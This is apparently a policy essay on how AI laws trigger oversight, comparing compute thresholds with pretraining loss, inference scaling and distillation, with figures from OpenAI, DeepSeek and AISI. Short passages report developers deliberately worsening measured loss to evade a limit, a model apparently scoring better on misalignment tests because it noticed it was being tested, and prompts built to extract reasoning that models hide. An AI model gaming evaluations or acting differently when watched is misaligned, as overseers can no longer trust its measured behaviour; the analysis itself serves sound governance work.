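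The exact ratio depends heavily on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times. The data are also in doubt, because the held-out text is small and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens can change a model's loss even if it predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

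Capability indexes do not show a matching jump. Techkoll summarizes an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and the indexes do not limit how much they use. Improving that skill raises benchmark scores but hardly changes the loss. If OpenAI improved mainly this skill until 2025 and mainly pretraining in 2026, the indexes could rise steadily through both periods. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

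The causes of the drop are also in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, the company finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. It could then apply its accumulated methods and run larger training jobs on chips it already had. On this account, the steep slope would not last.

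If gw is right, part of the drop in loss came from ordinary growth in compute, and compute thresholds would have covered the larger runs. If better methods caused most of it, the declared compute would have grown much less than the models improved. The loss curve doesn't show how much each contributed, because OpenAI published it without the compute used for each model. Anthropic disclosed only that most of its models are below 10^26 FLOP, so its efficiency gain can't be calculated either. A regulator would need loss and compute for the same models to calculate these gains, and no current law requires both.

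Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct because its loss had kept declining while OpenAI's was flat. Anthropic's capability scores sped up earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that continues into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the rate of improvement roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, and suggests that the two companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of the four measures it examined had sped up and attributed this to reasoning models, which supports the importance of the new training methods in general.

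### Could loss replace compute as the trigger?

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, expressed in loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a certain milestone. A government could use loss more modestly, by requiring a report on any model whose loss falls below a set value.

机器之心 summarizes Pachocki's reasons. Loss covers a wide range of abilities in one figure, and models do not reach a maximum score on it, as they do on ordinary benchmarks. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Loss is useful for reporting mainly because it reflects better pretraining methods. If a company triples its effective compute without using more chips, the loss falls while the declared FLOP stay the same. A METR researcher quoted by Mowshowitz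 considers loss a better measure than compute for roughly this reason.

Choosing the value would be difficult. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model is already at 0.732. If METR's recent slope continued, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the 2022 to 2025 slope, it would take about one and a half to two and a half years. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Hooker made much the same complaint about compute thresholds in 2024.

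Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A reporting trigger based on loss has the same problem. If a law had required reports on OpenAI models with a loss below 0.89, it would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable o3. A compute threshold at least counts the operations used in reinforcement learning, even if they are too few to push a model over the threshold.

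Kaplan's second objection is that developers can make their loss look worse with almost no downside. According to 机器之心, they could change how quickly the weights adjust at the end of pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. The model could be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers neither see nor pay for the loss, whereas a company that wants a low capability score has to sell a worse product or lie.

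The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that starts predicting several tokens at a time, because that might be a real improvement in method. Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

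Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this is riskier because a badly designed task can reward bad behavior. As preliminary evidence, Anthropic compared four models with the same post-training. In automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, scores improved with size from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Fable also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. A duty to report would give companies much less reason to change how they train, unless the report led to expensive further duties.

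Larsen and colleagues also warn that under a limit, companies would go on discovering better methods that they could not yet use, and capability could jump if someone stole the methods or the limit ended. This problem applies mainly to limits, because reporting does not stop anyone from training and so creates no backlog of unused methods. They still support Pachocki's proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down and want a third party to oversee it.

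They also expect that an outside body could fairly easily create one test set for all companies, which would remove the differences between the companies' private texts. Measuring loss per character would deal with different tokenizers. Checking the result would take little computing, because an inspector only has to run the pretrained model on the text, whereas verifying training compute means reconstructing months of work. But the inspector needs access to the model as it was before post-training, and has to be sure that the company has not handed over a weaker copy. Outside observers would have very little evidence of a model's loss, because a low loss does not show up in chip purchases and cloud bills the way a large training run does.

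A loss trigger would also take effect later than a compute threshold. A developer can forecast its loss from smaller runs, but it does not know the actual figure until pretraining is well under way. The trigger would then miss gains from post-training, because post-training produces no new pretraining loss to report. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems.

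## OpenAI's o1 and o3: more computing spent on each answer

Part of the gain from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 came from letting the models write out long reasoning before they answered. A developer or a customer can increase the compute used for this reasoning at any time after training without changing the weights, so a model can become more capable without the developer having anything new to report.

### How extra work improves an answer

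A language model handles text one token at a time, and each token passes through the network once. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual estimate of the cost:

inference compute ≈ 2 × P × T

Generating T tokens with a model that has P active parameters takes about 2PT FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train on the same number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 8.1 × 10^17 for a million tokens. The true figure is higher for long texts, because each new token also requires computation over all the tokens before it.

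The extra tokens can go into one long attempt, in which the model works step by step, notices mistakes and tries another approach. They can also go into many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, but extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving it. Someone also has to find the correct attempt. That is easy when success is easy to check, as when a program can test the answers or a hacker can see that a break-in has worked. Without such a check, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which helps only if the model tends to be right. On a question with two possible answers, if a model is right 60% of the time, the most common of 101 answers is right about 98% of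 the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that figure is about 2%.

### From o1 to the token budgets of 2026

OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024. It reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that the model kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem.

Three months later, o3 took the second method further. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a test of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of the model at two compute settings. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 scored 75.7% within the test's normal cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, which roughly halved its errors. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gives the cost of the cheaper setting as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If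 cost rose in line with compute, the expensive setting cost nearly $2,900 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained this preview on the test's public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured the effect much more thoroughly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five tests:

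| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

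The small gains on the two software tests are weak evidence about the effect of larger budgets, since the usual budgets were already large. But on HealthBench, even a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any of the answers the model submitted was correct, which overstates what a user who couldn't check the answers would get.

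A model can check whether a hack has worked, and extra computing improves hacking a lot. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes 80% of the time. On a set of narrow cyber tasks, the best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI had earlier found that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold gain would take about 13 months of AI progress.

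This compute is tiny compared with the laws' thresholds. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens, which is a millionth of the EU's threshold.

### How much training can inference replace?

Toby Ord proposed a rule of thumb in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

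An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10,000 times the usual inference compute is an increase of four orders of magnitude. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. With that much inference compute, the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, even though it would perform like a model trained with well over California's.

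The 0.7 is a midpoint. The underlying research suggests that multiplying inference compute by 10 helps as much as multiplying training compute by between 3 and 10, so replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes between 10 and 100 times the inference compute. This substitution has a limit, because each method of using extra tokens eventually plateaus. Ord expected that a model of GPT-4's generation could not make good use of 100,000 times the compute, but also that developers would keep finding ways to delay the plateau.

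### Ord's two branches

Ord distinguishes between using inference compute to serve users and using it inside the laboratory to train the company's next model. These two uses have very different effects on a threshold.

In the first case, the threshold still measures training compute correctly, but training compute becomes a weaker guide to what the model can do. Anyone willing to pay for more computing per answer can get a model below the threshold to match one above it. The cost limits how widely this happens. If each task needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so a sudden effect on the whole economy becomes less likely. But an attacker may need only a few successes, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that more models become good enough for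 this kind of misuse. Serving users also doesn't require one huge data center, so governments that monitor the largest sites would see less.

In the second case, the company runs its current model for a long time on each answer, keeps the best results and trains a new model to produce equally good answers quickly. It can then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves, which made it play much better than the network could alone. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185, when the best humans were in the low 3,000s. The final network reached 3,055 even without search, because training had built gains from the earlier searches into its weights.

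Nobody has shown publicly that language models can improve this much this way. Most useful work has no clear measure of success like winning a game of Go. Ord lists other obstacles, such as rounds that take too long or gains that quickly run out.

The EU's compute threshold handles this second use better than California's, because the EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data and California does not list it. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP by generating 50 trillion tokens. Ord therefore expects such training to cross the EU's threshold. But whether it does depends on how a company arranges the training. Suppose the company runs ten rounds of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. If each round continues from the previous weights, their compute is added together under the guidelines and totals 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. If each round instead trains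 a new model on the previous model's answers, the guidelines leave out the earlier models' training, and each new model can stay at 2 × 10^24.

The other weakness is timing. Ord writes that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market, so a company could greatly improve its best model without any outsider knowing. Under the guidelines, companies should give notice earlier, when total compute crosses the threshold. However, a company that keeps a model for its own use may argue that the Act does not apply. Ansari cites legal research concluding that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how its duties would apply to such use.

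### Two verdicts on thresholds

In the February 2025 essay, Ord warned that inference scaling could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds. In the October GovAI report, he said only that it complicates them. He reasoned that models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones that used a great deal of compute.

A more confident defense came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project that gives its author's own view, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument on public benchmark results. Models with more training compute scored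 higher at every token budget, and the gains from extra tokens shrank in every period since reasoning models appeared. The author concludes that thresholds remain viable against the first use of inference compute.

The post estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the increase appears smaller in its own data. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models with ten times as much training compute. Each token also takes less compute on a smaller model. If parameters and training data shrink in equal proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the FLOP.

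The evidence for a plateau is also limited. Ruiloba Portilla measured it on four question-answering benchmarks, and acknowledges that the analysis leaves out making repeated attempts and selecting among them. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. Most of the training figures for closed models are also estimates by outsiders, which can be far off, as the recent revisions for Claude Opus show.

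Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about inference inside the laboratory. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a given level of ability fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of calculating it give factors from 27 to 32,000. At the median rate, reasoning data that costs $1 million to generate today would cost about $14,000 in a year. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of operations. The rest comes from methods that need fewer operations, so a company can generate the same data with less compute to report.

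The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different thresholds. A ban at 10^24 leaves a wide margin below today's best models, so it can tolerate some models performing as well as others trained with ten times the compute, but a reporting rule at 10^26 has no such margin.

### Does a large training run still have to come first?

Defenders of thresholds can argue that inference only amplifies abilities a model gained in training. In the formula for repeated attempts, more attempts don't help if p is zero. More generally, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that a model lacking a skill the task requires will fail however long it reasons. Test results also support the defenders' argument. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, and Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher on every benchmark compared. AISI tested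 models on an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The oldest model stopped improving early as inference increased, while newer ones kept improving.

So some large training run does have to come first, but it doesn't have to be large enough to trigger a report. Newer models use extra tokens better, but they haven't necessarily had more training compute. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Nesov now places below California's threshold, were among the ten models still improving at 50 million tokens. The EU's lower threshold catches more models but may still miss some. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched o1's reported results with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

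### Proposals to count inference

Requiring a report when a model's total inference compute passes some threshold would mostly identify popular models. Llama 3.1 405B would match its training compute after processing 47 trillion tokens, even if they all came from harmless requests about recipes and homework. A single dangerous cyberattack might take 10^19 FLOP, a tiny fraction of that amount.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a combined measure instead:

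a · log(training compute) + b · log(inference compute)

where a and b are weights. Ord's rule of thumb has the same form, with weights of 1 and 0.7. A regulator can find out the training term once, but the inference term changes with every task and every customer's budget. Ord raised this objection in the February essay, arguing that current thresholds aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". The developer could not fill in the form until it knew what its customers would do.

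Ord suggests keeping the law focused on the model. It would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, that have been post-trained to use a lot of inference. Ord concedes that this would make a clear rule less clear. It might also amount to a general threshold of 10^24, because almost every leading model now reasons before it answers, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the training for this can take very little compute.

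Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model, and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. Both duties could go into annexes to the EU's code of practice. But an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task. McFadyen and colleagues limited their models to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, yet allowed up to 30 million tokens in total for a single attempt at SWE-Bench Pro. A regulator given the accurate figure of 16,000 would have learned almost nothing about what the model could do. The budget for a whole task would be more useful, but the customer's software often sets that, and anyone running an open model can set it as high as they like.

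The companies that serve models are the natural ones to count the computing spent on each answer. Ansari's survey of 20 ways to govern AI at the time of use found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record the tokens in every request for billing, and account for reasoning tokens separately. A government could ask for these records soon. To convert tokens into FLOP, it would also need each model's active parameter count, which companies often keep secret. These counts vary so much that one token takes about 11 times as many operations on Llama 3.1 405B as on DeepSeek-V3. The records also don't show which requests belong to the same task if a customer spreads the work over several accounts or providers.

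Token records are useless when the user owns the chips. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms as inadequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, and none as fully adequate. Monitoring individual requests also raises privacy problems, because it is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to a company's report on a training run. Any fixed threshold in tokens or FLOP would go out of date as models need fewer to do the same work.

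These problems help explain why no current law uses inference compute as a reporting trigger. Ansari found that the EU Act and Executive Order 14110 impose no duties based on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for much stricter international agreements and lists limits on total training compute, post-training compute and cluster speed, but none on total inference compute. A limit on cluster speed does affect inference indirectly, because it applies to the chips whatever they are used for.

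Existing rules can still address inference compute through what they require reports to contain. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account when they assess a model's risks. AISI recommends publishing scores across a range of budgets and is trying to work out how large a budget must be before increasing it no longer lets a model complete harder tasks. Those scores could show an official that a model with a 2-hour horizon at one price has a 14-hour horizon at a higher one. Ord also suggests selecting models by their measured ability at a high inference budget. He thinks the EU could do this under its present law by using its power to designate models, but that California could not under SB 53. The tests would be expensive at 50 million tokens per attempt.

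## DeepSeek's R1: abilities passed from one model to another

Long written reasoning takes a lot of computing to produce, but a company can save the text and use it to train other models, which may be much smaller or belong to someone else. This is called distillation. A developer trains one model, the student, to produce answers similar to those of a strong model, the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published most of the figures.

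### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects questions, preferably ones whose answers a program can check. The teacher model writes its reasoning and an answer to each, often several times, and the developer throws away the wrong or unreadable attempts. The developer then trains the student model to predict the next token in the remaining attempts, as in pretraining. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token it chose. Outside customers usually get only the text, without these probabilities.

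The small language model DistilBERT is an early example of abilities passing from one model to another. It kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, according to an essay Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind.

A student model gains more than its own training compute would otherwise allow because it skips reinforcement learning and learns from solutions its teacher has already found. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a weak model produces few of them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from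 15.6% to 77.9%. The same approach had failed on DeepSeek's smaller models, which started to repeat themselves as their answers got longer.

### What R1 and its students cost

R1 starts from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2.66 million GPU-hours and all of V3's training at 2.79 million, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That cost excludes earlier research and experiments.

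R1 added only 147,000 GPU-hours, worth $294,000. If the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining, that is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to 3.5 × 10^24. Epoch AI's essay put the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at a fifth of V3's pretraining compute, but DeepSeek's GPU-hours suggest about 4%. This suggests that outside estimates of post-training compute can be far off even for a model with open weights and a long technical paper.

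DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning answers from an intermediate version of R1. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation and came largely from the data pipeline for V3. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. For comparison, DeepSeek also gave Qwen2.5-32B, the parent of one student, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher. Guo and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

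| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| The same parent with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student model beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but scored well below it in science and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

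The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the full set has about 4.3 billion. DeepSeek trained on it two or three times, which takes roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student. Creating the examples took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at the efficiency of pretraining. The training and the creation of the examples together used less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

Later work closed most of the remaining gap in mathematics. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model trained without reinforcement learning scored 79.2% on the same AIME, though only 65.7% on the science questions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a model from another developer, Skywork, that matched R1 in mathematics with 79.7%. Skywork had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which DeepSeek had built on Alibaba's model, so three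 companies each did part of the training.

### Whose compute counts

Epoch AI's essay separates the compute behind a student into its own training, the teacher's training and the teacher's work in producing its outputs. A student that starts from an existing model also has a parent, whose training adds a fourth amount. The EU's guidelines and California's SB 53 treat them differently:

| Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
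|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | Counts | Counts |
| Training of the parent | Counts | Counts |
| Producing the teacher's answers | Counts, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not listed |
| Training of the teacher | Does not count | Not listed |

SB 53's list of training stages ends with "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Although a teacher model precedes its student, training the student does not modify the teacher. The natural reading is therefore that the teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total, even if one company owns both models.

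The result then depends on where the student's weights come from. Suppose a company has a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and uses 5 × 10^25 to train a smaller student. If it makes the student by deleting parts of the teacher's network and retraining the rest, the student is a modified version of the teacher, so its total is 3.5 × 10^26, above California's threshold. If the company starts from random weights and trains on the teacher's answers, the total is 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. The two students could be equally capable. California's rules would still cover the teacher, but the company could sell the second student without publishing a transparency report.

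In the EU, the company would still have to file a notification for the second student. It would also count the compute used to produce the answers, which it can work out from its own records. This is usually a modest addition. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI's essay calls a relatively extreme case.

Training compute is harder to count when a model learns from another company's model. The EU's broad wording suggests that the compute used to generate answers bought from a competitor counts too, but the buyer can't calculate it without knowing how many parameters the competitor's model uses per token. This gap would rarely matter. If a company bought 10 billion tokens from a model with a trillion active parameters, generating them would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Training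 the competitor's model takes far more compute, but the EU leaves that out.

The EU's separate rule for companies that modify other firms' models would not cover this case. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers would reach the rule's threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, only if Alibaba had trained the model on fewer than about 39 billion tokens. For comparison, DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens.

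Lawmakers could count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, but then even a weak student would be assigned the teacher's full amount. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student would count as having used more than 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as R1. Any student of a model above 10^26 FLOP would meet California's definition, even if a hobbyist trained it in a weekend.

It can also be hard to tell which model was the teacher. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek used no synthetic data to pretrain V3, but that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models without DeepSeek querying them. DeepSeek's own models also learned from each other. R1 began as V3's pretrained weights and used some of V3's post-training data, while the finished V3 had learned reasoning from an R1-series model.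 Adding up the teachers' compute would count the same pretraining twice.

### The American accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts, resellers that remove information about the customer, and prompts designed to bring out reasoning that the American models normally hide.

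The agencies note that DeepSeek's widely cited $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. The FLOP total also leaves out the computing done on another company's chips to produce that data.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports an allegation that DeepSeek used American models to generate training data for R1 and other models. Guo and colleagues describe R1's reasoning examples as the output of DeepSeek's own model, and their statement about OpenAI's answers concerns only pretraining. The public evidence does not settle whether the allegation is true of R1. The American models allegedly used include Grok 4, which came out about six months after R1, so at least part of the accusation must concern later DeepSeek models.

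None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The same article reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common practice, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures. The Commerce Ministry had answered an earlier accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the same way. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while defending the practice as widespread.

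Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

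A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, was more cautious than the official. Just Security quotes him as calling theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

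More than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents reviewed by Reuters show that the practice is common. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. But such documents show only that developers used American output. Measuring its effect would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the American answers and one without.

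DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5-32B comes closest to such a comparison. The student scored 26 points higher on the AIME than the model trained without a teacher. However, DeepSeek built the teacher and trained the student itself, and the test used a fairly small model. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical but that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. These findings fit the view that distillation helps a company catch up, but they don't show how much of the catching up it explains.

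The gains may also depend on continued access to American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not last as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). However, a distilled model keeps the abilities it already has, so blocking access would affect only later models.

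### A register of where models come from

A government could ask developers to declare each model's parent, its teachers, and the source and amount of training data that came from other models, instead of adding the teacher's compute to the student's. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the developer would list Qwen2.5-32B as the parent, R1 and V3 as the teachers, and 804,745 training examples. An official could then see that a model with a tiny training run had learned from a much stronger one, and ask for tests.

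Developers of open models already publish some of this information. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites the pages for DeepSeek's students on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Those pages list the parent and the approximate number of R1 examples. A legal register would need a cutoff, since most new models have probably been trained on some AI-written text from the web. The register could cover only deliberate use of another model's output. A cutoff based on quantity could miss small, carefully chosen sets like the one from Shanghai.

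The parent model is the easiest part to check, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and an inspector who has both models can compare them. Heavy retraining or merging several models would make the relationship less clear.

To check which model was the teacher, an inspector needs the student's training data. The inspector could take a random sample of the training examples and search for them among the answers that the alleged teacher's company has sent out. This would work even if the buyer had used resellers to hide its identity, because the search matches text rather than accounts. But the company must have kept those answers, or at least digital fingerprints of them, which raises privacy problems for ordinary customers. Translating or rewriting the answers would defeat an exact match. A dishonest developer could also leave incriminating examples out of the data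 it hands over, so the inspector would need some proof that the data is complete.

Without the data, an outsider has to look for traces in the student's behavior. If a model uses the teacher's characteristic phrases, or even gives the teacher's name as its own, that is weak evidence, since it could have picked these up from the web. A company could plant rare patterns in the answers it sends to a suspicious account and later look for them in new models. The September advisory similarly recommends subtly changing the output for suspected distillers without telling them, but in order to spoil the data. The Next Web objects that this would give worse answers to any ordinary customer suspected by mistake.

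Honest declarations would be hardest to get in the cases that interest governments most. A developer that names Claude or GPT as a teacher may be admitting to a breach of contract, and a Chinese company has no reason to admit that to an American agency. Keeping the entries confidential would remove some of the risk. The EU could also require declarations from any company that wants to sell its model there. A company that uses its own model as the teacher has less reason to hide it, and the register would mostly record what its engineers already know.

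## OpenAI's 10,000-agent proof: abilities of a system of agents

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program, and receives the result before choosing the next. OpenAI has not reported what one agent could do alone. The proof therefore shows the ability of the whole system, which included the model, its tools, thousands of copies working together and the staff who directed them.

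The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Credit for the result is disputed because OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

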